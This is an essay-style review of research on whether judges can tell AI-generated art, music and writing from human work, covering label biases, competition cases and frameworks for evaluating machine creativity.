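Training can help if people find out which of their answers were wrong. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged texts by humans and GPT-4o in various genres. Some learned whether they had been right after each text, others only at the end. The first group became significantly more accurate and better at judging how far to trust their own answers. Many participants started with wrong ideas about how rigid or readable machine text is, and the feedback corrected them. This supports Davis's expectation that readers of poetry would do much better after seeing labelled examples, though the experiment did not test his poems.

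The gains from a short course may be modest. Training raised intelligence analysts' d′ by 0.36, a gain that would take an unbiased judge of single works from 60% correct to about 67%. Training can also fail to make people reliable. Ha and colleagues cite an older study of machine-made faces in which accuracy stayed below 65% even after people had been taught how to recognise them.

The feedback experiment used only one model, GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether the lessons would carry over to another. Someone who has learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing has probably learned some traits of machine writing in general and some specific to that model, and only the general ones will still be useful with later models. Organisers who train their judges should therefore use recent output from the system they intend to test, then check the judges' accuracy on works not used in training.

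### The best people and the best software

On ordinary images in 2024, Hive was clearly better than the best artists. It was right 98% of the time, compared with 83% for the experienced artists. It called none of the 280 human works machine-made, although a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1% would be consistent with that result. The experienced artists called about one in five human works machine-made, so most of their accusations would be false in a competition with few machine-made entries. Other programs made this error more often than the artists did. Illuminarty called 67% of the human works machine-made.

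The artists were more useful when someone had altered the images. The program Glaze makes small changes to a picture to stop AI models from copying the artist's style, but people can also apply it to machine-made pictures. Hive missed 21% of the machine-made images treated with Glaze and the experienced artists missed only 9%, although the artists still mistook many more human-made images for machine-made ones than Hive did.

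Combining people with software, as Ha and colleagues recommend, improved accuracy in their study only on altered images. They took the more confident of two verdicts, Hive's and one expert's. This raised accuracy on Glazed images from 87% for Hive alone to 93%, but lowered it on ordinary images from 98% to 92%, because confident artists overruled Hive's correct verdicts.

With articles, the best people and the best software were about equal. The five readers' majority vote caught 149 of 150 machine articles and flagged no human ones. The best version of Pangram also caught 149 but wrongly flagged four human articles, a difference small enough to be chance. Other programs were much easier to evade. Binoculars, a free detector, caught 93% of Claude's ordinary articles but only 7% of those that o1-pro had written to avoid the clues the experts relied on.

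People are much slower and more expensive than software. The readers cost $2.82 per article and had a week to judge each batch of 60. But they could explain their verdicts, which matters if an organiser has to tell an author why a poem or story looks machine-written.

### Where recognition has been reliable

Only one group in these studies distinguished human from machine writing almost perfectly, and it worked under favourable conditions. Five readers who had already proved accurate judged complete English articles, mostly of 600 to 800 words, and decided by majority vote. The machine-written articles came from general-purpose models, and even those meant to escape detection were disguised by paraphrasing or written instructions, not by training the models further.

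The closest result in the arts comes from the experienced artists in 2024, who did well with generators they knew but were too ready to accuse human artists of using AI. No group of musicians, poets or novelists has shown comparable accuracy. A good next test would be to give Russell and colleagues' five readers the literary excerpts from fine-tuned models that Pangram almost always missed. Success would show that their skill extends to fiction and to models whose output no longer has the usual signs of machine prose.

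## What misleads judges about who made a work?

The most accurate readers know what machine prose looks like. Other judges rely on cues such as how much they like a work, whether it looks odd, or what someone has told them about its maker. These cues can lead many judges to the same wrong answer, so recognition rates sometimes fall well below 50%.

### How a label changes a story

Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published an experiment in 2026 that separates the effect of a story from the effect of what readers are told about who wrote it. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. The readers then rated its quality and how absorbing they found it. MIT Sloan Management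 Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* gives the fullest press account.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that AI-written stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones. Stories also scored about 3% higher when readers believed a person had written them. The label effect is the firmer finding because the same stories appeared under both labels. The AI's advantage rests on three AI stories and three human ones, and a different selection might have reversed it.

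In a statement quoted by dpa, the publisher emphasised that the highest ratings went to AI stories that readers believed to be human. This is to be expected if AI authorship and belief in human authorship each raise ratings and the two effects add up. In that case, a correctly labelled AI story would still rate about 3% higher than a correctly labelled human one.

The abstract of Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* describes a first experiment in which each person read and rated one story. In two further experiments, 905 other adults each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick the one written by a human. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. Some press accounts got the procedure wrong. Il Foglio says everyone read six stories, and Holloway, in *News Summary*, a bulletin for self-publishing authors, says the first group guessed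 who wrote theirs. The report by dpa that only four in ten succeeded gives just the lower result.

### A penalty that would not go away

A larger project looked for ways to remove the label effect. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In most of them, everyone read writing by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some readers that a person had written it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers believed that AI was involved, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. That is a drop of about 0.3 points for a story that would otherwise average 5 on a seven-point scale.

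The researchers' online appendix records what they tried.

| What they changed | What happened to the penalty |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narration | No consistent difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking about artistry or about objective quality | No difference |
| Having people first read about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | No difference |
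| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger in one experiment, no difference in three later ones |
| Saying that a person had used AI as a tool | Still a penalty, about as large |

With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. The team sensibly repeated the experiments that gave interesting results, and the effects of aliens and of humanising the AI disappeared. The last experiments also used award-winning stories by people. In *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports that readers judged a story as harshly when they thought its author had used AI as when they thought AI had written it alone.

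The penalty varies. One experiment with 2,755 people found a clear drop in enjoyment but not in creativity or quality. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early paper by the same team, found no meaningful effect for short stories. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. Perhaps a machine author seems less out of place in science fiction, though the experiment with robot characters only weakly supports this idea.

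Readers seem to mark a story down because they think it is less authentic and took less effort. In one of Raj, Berg and Seamans's experiments, the penalty vanished when the analysis controlled for how authentic readers thought the story was, and reversed when it controlled for perceived effort instead. But the same people gave all these ratings in one sitting, so readers who disliked a story because of its label might have rated its authenticity and effort lower as a result.

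The label may also affect what people say more than what they do. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked 654 people to assess a short story and say how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to read the ending. The AI label lowered their assessments but did not change how long they read or what they would give for the ending. In one experiment, Raj, Berg and Seamans let readers give up a ten-cent bonus to read another story, and the label did not affect that choice either. This was a weak test because the label on its own had not clearly lowered the first story's appeal.

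Most of these studies compare an AI label with a human one, so they cannot show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. *Know Your Author* (2026) can separate the two effects because it presents two short pieces of fiction by one AI system as human-written, as AI-written or with no label. The unlabelled version gives a baseline, although readers who see no label may still assume that a human or an AI wrote it.

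Researchers found this prejudice in visual art before chatbots could write stories. In *Putting the Art in Artificial* (2018), Rebecca Chamberlain and colleagues reported that people thought less of pictures they believed a computer had made, but that the prejudice weakened when they could watch a robot draw. Martin Ragot and colleagues (2020) asked 565 people to rate paintings for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning, and the paintings scored lower when they were presented as the work of AI.

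Judges in an imitation test aren't told who made a work, but a judge who suspects a machine may rate it lower. The effect is more direct in Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 Test, where the evaluator knows that a machine is answering. A 6% penalty could easily change whether an evaluator feels satisfied with a constraint such as "the ending should be funny", though it won't change whether a story contains a talking cat.

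### "Good, so a person made it"

People also infer the maker from how much they like the work, which is how Porter and Machery explained their readers' mistakes about poetry. If a judge comparing pairs of works always calls the preferred one human, the judge's recognition rate will equal the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the human work.

In 2020, assuming that a human made the work you prefer would have been a fairly good rule. Köbis and Mossink's readers preferred the amateurs' poems to GPT-2's but could not reliably tell them apart, so they would have done better to follow their taste. The rule fails once people prefer machine writing. Sears and Weisberg's first group rated ChatGPT's stories higher, and in one of the two later experiments people identified the human author only 39% of the time. If the 905 people in those two experiments were split about equally between them,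 guessing would almost never produce a score that low, so these readers were misreading a real difference. Following the rule would produce a score of 39% if they preferred the machine's story in 61% of pairs.

That figure is plausible, but the published summaries don't give it, and the people who rated the stories in the first experiment were not the ones who guessed who wrote them. The 52% in the other experiment also shows that the error isn't universal. With only a few pairs of stories, one unusually appealing machine story or one dull human one could explain much of the gap between the two results.

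Some judges do the opposite and assume that anything very polished came from a machine. This could explain why people in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* identified the machine's paintings more often than chance, even though a separate group preferred them. It also leads to accusations against careful human writers. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, a page about a dataset of people's guesses, lists polish, repetition, detail and punctuation among the features that "may feel revealing" but can also appear in human writing.

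Judges can interpret the same feature in opposite ways to fit a first impression. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that the same features of a text were judged in opposite ways depending on the author named. A reader might call a bare sentence restrained in a story labelled as human and flat in one labelled as AI. Labels shifted people's judgements by 13.7 percentage points in favour of supposedly human writing, and those of AI models by 34.3 points. Replacing human judges with a language model would therefore probably make this problem worse if the works carried labels.

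Asking readers in the Czech poetry study to rate a poem before guessing who wrote it would not have settled whether liking the poem influenced their guesses, because they might have based the guess on the rating.

### Signs that have stopped working

Many people learned to recognise machine pictures by their faults, especially hands with too many fingers. The strength of this evidence depends on how often machines and people each produce the fault, which changes as generators improve. In a hypothetical example, 40% of an early generator's pictures of people contain a malformed hand, compared with 2% of human pictures. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, a picture with a malformed hand is 20 times as likely to be by the machine as by a person. A picture with normal hands is about 1.6 times as likely to be by a person as by the machine (0.98 / 0.60).

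Now suppose that a newer generator gets hands wrong in 4% of its pictures. A bad hand then only doubles the odds that a machine made the picture, and good hands barely change them (0.98 / 0.96 ≈ 1.02). A judge who still uses the old odds will be too quick to credit a picture with good hands to a human, and far too quick to accuse an artist who draws hands badly. The figures are invented, but newer generators do make fewer mistakes with hands.

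As a clue, oddness in general has the same weakness. In Microsoft's quiz, most players presumably thought the photograph of the helicopter was too strange to be real. In the 1960s, by contrast, Noll's colleagues took disorder as a sign of a human artist because they expected a computer to be neat. People's expectations of machines had changed in between, and neither group's came from studying the program they were judging.

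Other stereotypes concern what machines supposedly can't do. Weisberg told dpa that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. A reader who assumes this will take a moving story as proof of a human author. The belief is harder to correct than one about fingers because no visible improvement contradicts it. A reader who is moved by a machine's story and never learns who wrote it will keep the belief, and probably hold it a little more strongly.

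### Sure and wrong

Overconfidence is the gap between how sure judges are and how often they are right. If a judge is 80% sure on average but right only 55% of the time, the gap is 25 percentage points. Organisers can measure it only if they ask judges how confident they are in each answer, as in the baroque music test of October 2026.

Everyday experience tends to increase overconfidence, because people rarely learn which machine-made pictures they mistook for human work. Suppose someone scrolls past 100 machine-made pictures in a month, correctly suspects 20 and takes the other 80 for human work. This person remembers being right all 20 times, despite having recognized only 20% of the machine-made pictures.

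In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, people who received no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Feedback largely removed this tendency. A belief such as "machines write stiffly" would produce this pattern, because judges would be most confident about the stiffest texts, some of which were written by people. Nils Köbis and colleagues found similar overconfidence outside the arts in *Fooled Twice* (2021), where participants could not reliably tell faked videos from real ones but overestimated how well they had done.

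Confidence is therefore a poor tie-breaker when judges disagree, as Ha and colleagues found when they combined artists' judgements with those of software. A panel that discusses its verdicts may have the same problem if the member who sounds most certain persuades the others. It is still worth asking judges how confident they are, because organisers can then check whether a particular judge is right more often when more certain.

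### Works that judges already know

Recognising a famous work raises the score without any skill at telling human work from machine work. If a share k of the judges know the human work in a pair, and the others are right with probability p, the recognition rate will be:

k + (1 − k)p

With k at 30% and everyone else guessing, the rate is 65%, which looks like a respectable ability to detect machines. The formula also gives a rough idea of what happened with Klimt's *The Kiss* in Gajewska's study. Her students were right about that pair 93.5% of the time and about the other pairs 70.7% of the time. If those who didn't know the painting did as well on it as on the other pairs, about 78% of the students must have recognised it:

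(0.935 − 0.707) / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 0.78

That seems believable for so famous a painting, although the Klimt pair might also have been easier for other reasons.

Familiarity can also mislead judges. A well-read judge would have had good reason to say a human wrote the Chaucer that ChatGPT copied, and a reader with a vague memory of Eliot could have mistaken one of the Kurzweil program's stanzas for Eliot's own. Asking judges whether they know a work helps in clear cases, but it doesn't reveal when a phrase sounds right to them only because they half-remember it.

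### What the prize juries missed

Prizes are the most publicised evidence that experts can't recognise machine art. In 2022 Jason Allen won a digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. He had entered it as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". The judges said afterwards that they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway.

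The judges had a truthful label and didn't understand it, so the case is weak evidence about whether they could have recognised a machine's work if they had tried. It is better evidence that the picture appealed to them. That appeal came from Allen as well as the generator, because he had worked through hundreds of versions, chosen among them and edited the result.

The German artist Boris Eldagsen entered *The Electrician*, an AI-generated image of two women in the style of an old photograph, in the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. It won the creative category of the open competition, but he refused the award, saying he had applied to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images. The organisers replied that he had told them about the AI's role before they announced the result and that they had accepted the picture as a collaboration. The dispute leaves it unclear what the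 jurors believed when they chose it. The jurors were in any case comparing photographs on merit, and one who wondered about the strange hands in the picture had no way to record that doubt.

Miles Astray did the opposite in 2024. He entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition. It shows a flamingo scratching itself with its head tucked out of sight, so it looks headless. The jury gave it third place and the public vote gave it first, but the organisers disqualified it when Astray revealed that it was a real photograph. The category labelled the picture as AI-made, and the jurors had no reason to doubt the label. The picture's oddness also fitted the stereotype of machine images. Its success doesn't contradict the experiments on label effects, because every entry in the category carried the same label, and a penalty common to all of them could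 not change the ranking.

None of these juries had to say who made the work, so their decisions don't measure how well judges recognize machine-made entries. News coverage distorts the picture further, because juries get attention for rewarding a machine-made entry but not for rejecting one. Even a careful jury that misses just 5% of machine-made entries has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of letting at least one through if it receives 20. An entry that gets through is likely to be among the best, and so among the most likely to win.

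In a comparable case from publishing, Hachette took on the horror novel *Shy Girl* and later withdrew it over suspected AI use. When its editors took the book on, they had presumably asked whether it would sell, not who had written it. A detector's score doesn't settle who wrote a book either, so the withdrawal shows only that a publisher will act on a suspicion, whether or not the suspicion is right.

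Juries that do look for machine-made work can mistake human work for it. In 2023 the organisers of a photography competition in Sydney disqualified Suzi Dougherty's picture of her son among mannequins because they suspected that AI had made it. She had taken it with her phone at a fashion exhibition. The mannequins' smooth, blank faces looked like the mistakes people expected AI to make.

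## If judges cannot tell, was the machine creative?

Anyone who calls a machine creative because it passed an imitation test is relying on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. The human works in the test are creative.
2. Judges cannot tell the machine's works from them.
3. Whatever makes a work creative shows in the work.
4. Therefore the machine's works are creative.
5. Therefore the machine is creative.

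The step from 4 to 5 also assumes that the machine, and not somebody else, did whatever made the works creative.

The first premise depends on which human works the organisers chose. If judges can't tell a program's greeting-card verses from a person's, both may be dull. Even if a program passes against competent amateurs, the result supports only a claim about everyday creativity, which Pease and Colton distinguish from eminent creativity, which affects many other people. That result would still be worth knowing because, as Loughran and O'Neill point out in *Generative Music Evaluation*, people who are not professional artists, poets or musicians have creative abilities too.

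The second premise can be false even when a machine passes. Readers who called ChatGPT's poems human more often than poems by human poets were responding to a difference, and Davis's simple rule about rhyme correctly sorted most of those poems. Judges who cannot tell have often just failed to use the differences well. The argument fails if one of those differences is what made the human poems creative.

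### Nobody can see novelty in a single work

The third premise is the weakest. Boden defines a creative work as new, surprising and valuable. Readers can form a view of a poem's value by reading it, but whether it is new depends on what other people wrote earlier. A machine that reproduces a forgotten masterpiece word for word will pass with every judge who hasn't read the original. Yet the machine has created nothing, whether we say that the copy isn't creative or that the text is creative but the machine isn't its author.

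Language models can do something close to this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. They also describe a 2025 finding that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had memorised far more of some books than researchers had thought. Extracting long parts of books from one of these models, Llama 3.1 70B, was straightforward.

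These researchers were trying to extract books, so their results show what models can reproduce, not how often they do it when someone asks for a new story. But models also copy when nobody wants them to, as ChatGPT did with Chaucer. A judge would be much less likely to notice a paragraph copied from an obscure novel than that famous passage.

A defender of the machine can reply that all artists borrow. According to Loughran and O'Neill, Emmy's creator, David Cope, held that there is no new music left to write, only existing snippets to rearrange. He defined creativity as connecting ideas that nobody had yet considered connected. This is a good defence of recombining earlier music, but not of reproducing it. Even on Cope's definition, someone has to compare the piece with earlier music to tell whether the connection is new, and listeners in an imitation test seldom have the means to do that.

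### Pastiche and polish

Pease and Colton think imitation tests encourage pastiche, meaning work that copies another artist's manner. Their example is a Photoshop filter that makes a photograph look remarkably like an Impressionist painting. The filter doesn't invent a way of painting or a new idea of what makes a picture good, so they find it very hard to call the process creative. They worry that researchers who want to pass such tests will build more programs like it.

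Pearce and Wiggins's defence is that the great symphonists also worked within an existing style. This shows that a machine needn't invent a form to be creative. But people who know Haydn's and Beethoven's symphonies well would rarely confuse them, because each composer did things with the form that the other hadn't. If a program has to pass for Mozart, any such discovery of its own makes it easier to catch. The defence therefore works better for a test that allows any Classical symphony than for one that requires the machine to sound like a particular composer.

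The style also matters less than what the maker started with. Mozart had no collection of his own mature symphonies to learn from, whereas a program that imitates them has one. The two could produce equally good pieces and still differ in how much they had to discover.

A related objection is that these tests reward surface effects. Hofstadter called the trick of adding random wobbles to a computer's lines to make them look hand-drawn "Artificial Wiggliness". Cohen's program AARON used it, and Hofstadter suspected that it largely explained why people credited AARON with artistic insight. The quality of a line is part of drawing, and nobody dismisses a human draughtsman for having a lively one, but a randomly generated wobble has no connection with what the picture shows. If AARON's drawings remained interesting without the wobble, the interest would have to come from something else, such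 as the composition.

### Does a judge need to know who made it?

Pease and Colton argue that judges need to know about the maker to assess creativity, but judges in an imitation test know nothing about the maker. They cite Askew, a reviewer who wrote about the poetry magazine *Anon*, where reviewers don't see the authors' names. Askew would think a certain poem about childbirth rather mediocre if a mother had written it, but insightful if a man had.

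The poem may be equally good in both cases, but the man would have had to imagine what the mother could remember, so he would have achieved something different. The example therefore shows that authors can differ in creativity even when their poems are equally good, and a blind judge can assess only how good the poem is.

Colton, Cook and colleagues argue in *On Acid Drops and Teardrops* that a computer's poem is fundamentally different from a human poem with exactly the same letters in the same order, because it won't have the same effect on a reader. They compare the two poems to a drop of acid and a tear, which look alike but affect people differently. The analogy is weak. Acid burns people whether or not they know what it is, but two identical poems can affect readers differently only if the readers believe different things about who or what wrote them. That may be a good reason to tell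 readers where a poem came from, but it doesn't make the texts different.

Telling judges who or what made a work can also bias them. In December 2013, Colton and colleagues entered two games by their program ANGELINA in Ludum Dare, a contest to make a video game in a few days. They disclosed that software had designed one game and concealed this for the other. Among 780 entries, the disclosed game came 282nd for innovation and the concealed one 525th, though the concealed game did better for humour. Colton and colleagues saw nothing particularly innovative about the disclosed game, and concluded that reviewers were giving it credit for the novelty of ANGELINA. Some reviewers said as much in their comments. Because the two games were different, it is unclear how much of the gap in innovation rank was due to the disclosure. But the comments suggest that knowing software designed a game can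 lead judges to rate the novelty of the software instead of the game.

### Who did the creative part?

Even if the works are creative, the credit may belong to a person who chose them. Suppose one in 100 of a program's poems is good. Someone who reads 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one good poem (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and can enter it in a test. The experiment with hand-picked GPT-2 poems showed that such selection changes how well judges can tell machine poems from human ones.

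Human artists also throw most of their work away, and photographers may keep one frame in a hundred. This doesn't count against them, because they do the choosing. When someone else chooses from a machine's output, that is a reason to withhold credit from the machine, but a machine that rejected 299 of its own poems for good reasons would deserve some credit for its taste.

A detailed prompt raises the same difficulty before the language model writes anything. If a person supplies the plot, setting, tone and final image, the model may still write good sentences, but judges who don't see the prompt can't tell whether they are admiring the model's writing or the person's ideas.

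Some people argue that a machine isn't creating if it gets its results by calculation, whatever the results look like. Loughran and O'Neill ask why anyone should hold machines to this standard. Critics explain painters through their teachers and influences without concluding that the painters weren't creative, and people rarely if ever ask a professional musician exactly how a piece came about. They do ask students, and Loughran and O'Neill suspect that treating machines as students reflects a feeling of superiority.

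Being able to explain how a machine made something doesn't rule out creativity. But there is a better reason than a belief in human superiority to question machines more closely than human artists. People already know roughly how humans write songs, and they ask a human songwriter about the process too when they suspect plagiarism. Listeners can't hear whether a program composed a tune or retrieved it, so asking is fair to the machine, as long as the answer "it calculated" doesn't count against it.

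### Elephants, children and intention

A different objection is that creating requires an intention, and machines have none. The composer Dave Soldier, who is also the Columbia University neuroscientist David Sulzer, explored this with "Naughtmusik", his name for sounds that resemble music but come from makers who don't intend to make art. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Soldier's premise was that genuine music requires a composer with intent, and he wanted to know whether listeners could tell when that intent was missing.

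For one group, the Tangerine Awkestra, Soldier recorded children aged two to nine on instruments they didn't know how to play. Five "sophisticated adults" then tried to identify Naughtmusik and were right in five of eight trials. If each trial had two possible answers, people who were only guessing would get five or more right 36% of the time. But listeners who were normally right 80% of the time would get five or fewer right in about 20% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence either way. Soldier also seems to have considered it inconclusive.

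He also co-founded the Thai Elephant Orchestra at a conservation centre for former working animals. NPR reports that the elephants learned to play enormous percussion instruments with mallets held in their trunks. In 2012 a chamber orchestra in New York performed an arrangement of one of their improvisations. *The Pleasure Principle*, an article on animal music in the magazine White Fungus, says that audience members asked to guess the composer gave answers ranging from John Cage and Charles Ives to Antonín Dvořák.

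That was a poor test because human players performed the piece from a human arrangement, and anyone asked to name a composer will naturally think of a person. The performers in both groups also probably had intentions. Soldier once put a wrong note in the middle of a xylophone belonging to an elephant named Prathida. She avoided the note until one day she began playing it and wouldn't stop. This may have been a musical preference or just a new game, but it doesn't seem accidental. The children lacked training, but they presumably meant to make their noises too.

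Still, Soldier's examples make it plausible that listeners can hear a piece as composed music when nobody intended it as a composition. If so, listeners who can't tell a machine's piece from a composer's have learned nothing about whether the machine intended anything.

One reply is that intention doesn't matter. In an essay that Colton and colleagues quote, the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is "neither available nor desirable as a standard" for judging whether a literary work succeeds. If they are right, the elephants' music can be good whatever the elephants had in mind, and so can a machine's. But this supports only the claim about the works in line 4. A sunset can be beautiful without anybody being creative, so the value of a piece alone can't show that its maker was creative.

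Even if creativity requires intention, it can't require planning every detail, because painters make use of spilled paint. But the painter notices that the spill looks good and decides to keep it. Some machines do a little of this, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, though whether such planning counts as intention depends on how much the word implies. Someone who had only read the couplet about the rabbit couldn't have known that the model had planned its ending.

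### Recognisable and original

The converse also fails, because judges may recognise a machine's work at once and still have good reason to call it original. Pease and Colton observe that people can often tell that a child made a drawing, or guess an author's nationality, and that it would be absurd to call someone less creative for that reason alone. They extend this to the Vogelkop bowerbird, which decorates the lawn in front of its bower to attract a mate and has been known to use Snickers wrappers. Nobody would mistake the result for a human garden. They use the term "carbon fascism" for the insistence that only biological creativity deserves study.

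In mathematics, Anthropic's counterexample about invariant subspaces carries Claude's name, so readers know who found it, but that doesn't make the result less new. A machine might similarly write music with a structure that no human composer would choose. That music would fail every imitation test, perhaps because of the feature that made it worth hearing.

Loughran and O'Neill conclude that human judgement may hold machines back, and ask what would happen if people couldn't recognise the greatness in a machine's work. They would like to see measures that don't depend on human opinion. One of their projects evolves a population of artificial critics and favours those whose opinions of melodies agree with the rest, but the critics could all agree on something worthless. Loughran and O'Neill also acknowledge that music judged only by computers might seem to be written for computers. They quote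 a suggestion from Boden that keeps a place for human listeners. The best vindication, Boden suggests, would be a program whose ideas at first perplexed or even repelled people, but which then persuaded them that the ideas were valuable.

### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Researchers who build creative software have proposed other ways to evaluate it, but for a long time they seldom used them. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) surveyed 75 papers about supposedly creative programs and found that only a third of the programs had been evaluated for creativity. The evaluations rarely involved people outside the team that built the program.

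Simon Colton argues that people should not perceive a program as creative unless it shows skill, appreciation and imagination, which he calls the "creative tripod". An imitation test gives some evidence of skill but almost none of appreciation, the ability to assess what one has made. A machine needs that ability to select its own best work. Agres, Forth and Wiggins (2017) similarly distinguish between systems that only generate, systems that use feedback and systems that can reflect on what they do.

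Colton's program The Painting Fool shows what appreciation might involve. At a 2013 exhibition in Paris, it read newspaper articles, set its "mood" by how positive or negative they were, and chose a quality for each portrait, such as "bleary". After painting, it used an image-recognition network to check whether the portrait had that quality and reported the result to the sitter. When its mood was at its worst, it sometimes refused to paint, quoted a depressing phrase from the news and added that it had used no random numbers. It chose the day's first article according to the time of day, which is about as arbitrary as using a random number. But the program could give a reason for each decision and compare the picture with its aim, and a visitor could not have learned either of these things from the picture.

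Colton's tripod doesn't specify who decides whether a program has skill, appreciation and imagination. Jordanous notes that Colton applied it to two of his own programs and found both creative. Loughran and O'Neill point out that, in Colton's framework, the programmer, the computer and the audience can each contribute any of the three qualities. Recording who contributed each one will show when a curator supplied all the appreciation.

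### FACE and IDEA

Pease and Colton's FACE model divides a creative act into framing (an account of the work and its background), aesthetic (a standard for judging it), concept and expression. For each, a program can produce either a single item or a method for producing more of them. Pease and Colton illustrate the model with Gustav Verbeek's comic strips, which continue the story when the reader turns the page upside down.

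| Part | A single item | A method for producing more |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | An account of the artist's motives | A way to generate new justifications |
| Aesthetic | Art should have different meanings from different viewpoints | A way to generate such standards |
| Concept | The picture must make sense upside down | A way to find other viewpoints, such as a quarter turn |
| Expression | One particular picture | A way to draw things with two meanings, such as a hat that doubles as a mouth |

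Judges in an imitation test usually see only the expression in the bottom row. FACE also covers whether the program or a person came up with the idea of upside-down pictures, which is what Lovelace's objection is about. Pease and Colton suggest that a program that invents and uses its own aesthetic could count as more creative than one that applies an aesthetic it was given. They also suggest counting creative acts over a period of time, which seems less promising. A single brush stroke can count as an act, so a fast program could score well by painting a great deal. Language models will supply an aesthetic and a justification for any picture on request, so evaluators would have to check that the stated aesthetic influenced the picture.

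The companion model, IDEA, measures a work's effect on an audience. Each person reports a change in well-being, w, from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better), and the mental effort they spent on the work, from 0 to 1. If m is the average of w, then:

- popularity = (1 + m) / 2
- divisiveness = the average distance of w from m
- provocation = the average effort

Suppose one painting leaves everyone unmoved (every w is 0), while another delights half the audience (w = 1) and appals the rest (w = −1). Both have a popularity of 0.5, but the first has a divisiveness of 0 and the second a divisiveness of 1. An imitation test could give both paintings the same result. Other scores combine these measures; "acquired taste", for example, is the average of popularity and provocation.

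IDEA assumes an ideal audience that knows the background to the work and how the software was developed, which no real audience does. It also leaves open which effects are desirable. Because it measures impact, the elephants' concert could score well even if nobody had settled whether the elephants were creative.

The same framework describes six stages in a program's development. At first, the program's work depends closely on the examples that inspired it. Later it makes new things that people can still judge by existing standards, and eventually things so unfamiliar that people have no context for judging them. An imitation test best suits the early and middle stages. After that, a program will tend to score lower as it becomes more independent of its examples.

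### Stating what "creative" means first

Jordanous's own procedure, SPECS, has three steps. Evaluators state what it means for a system of this kind to be creative, turn that statement into standards, and test the system against each standard. To help with the first step, Jordanous identified 694 words that scholars use unusually often when they write about creativity and grouped them into 14 components of creativity. Evaluators can decide which components matter most for the art in question.

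She tried SPECS on four programs that improvise music. GenJam, which evolves jazz solos, came out as the most creative overall. Other methods gave fairly similar rankings, but SPECS gave the programmers much more information about each system's strengths and weaknesses. People also found it easier to use than a direct question about how creative a system was, which they struggled to answer without a definition.

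The components reflect what scholars write about, which may not be what matters most in a jazz solo. Evaluators who start from different definitions could also rank the same programs differently. But they have to publish their definitions, so a critic can see why the rankings differ. The argument from an imitation test also depends on a definition of creativity, which is implicit in its third premise.

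SPECS doesn't automatically detect copying. To check for it, evaluators could borrow from Graeme Ritchie's 18 criteria, which Jordanous summarises. Ritchie compares a program's output with its "inspiring set", the examples that guided its construction, and asks how much of the output is new, typical of its kind and valuable. One criterion is met when a good share of the new work is both atypical and highly valued. An imitation test tends to penalise that combination. Evaluators choose the weights and cut-offs, so they can favour a program by adjusting them. The method also requires access to the inspiring set. That was easy when a program learned from a few hundred chorales, but for a commercial language model, usually only the company that trained it could make the comparison.

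## What would a fair panel need?

Suppose an AI company wants to show that readers cannot tell its model's short stories from those of published authors, and that the stories are just as creative. These claims need separate panels, because people who are trying to spot machine-written stories may rate a story lower as soon as they suspect a machine wrote it. One panel should guess whether a person or the model wrote each story. The other should rate the stories without knowing that a machine wrote any of them.

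To test both claims, independent organisers could write 125 briefs and give each one to a human writer and to the model, producing 250 new stories of about 1,500 words each. Suppose nine judges read each story, and answers about the same story have a correlation of 0.2. By the earlier formulas, their 2,250 answers would carry about as much information as 865 independent ones, just enough to show that a group of judges cannot tell the model's stories from the human ones. A contest with 30 briefs would be too small to show that, though it could still show that judges can tell the difference.

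### Choosing the human writers

The organisers should decide whom the machine will compete against before the writing starts, because this choice can determine the result. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) summarises an experiment in which ten experts read 12 *New Yorker* stories, each alongside three machine versions of the same plot. They put the human story first in 89% of cases. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, all now outdated, but the comparison would be lopsided with any model, because few human writers would do well against *New Yorker* stories either.

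At the other extreme, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited members of the public as the human writers for *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, paying them $3.25 for about 20 minutes' work. A different person handled each stage of a story, from the plan to the last revision. Readers rated these stories 4.35 out of 7 for creativity and those by AI agents 5.10. This is useful evidence about quick work by strangers, but not about professional authors.

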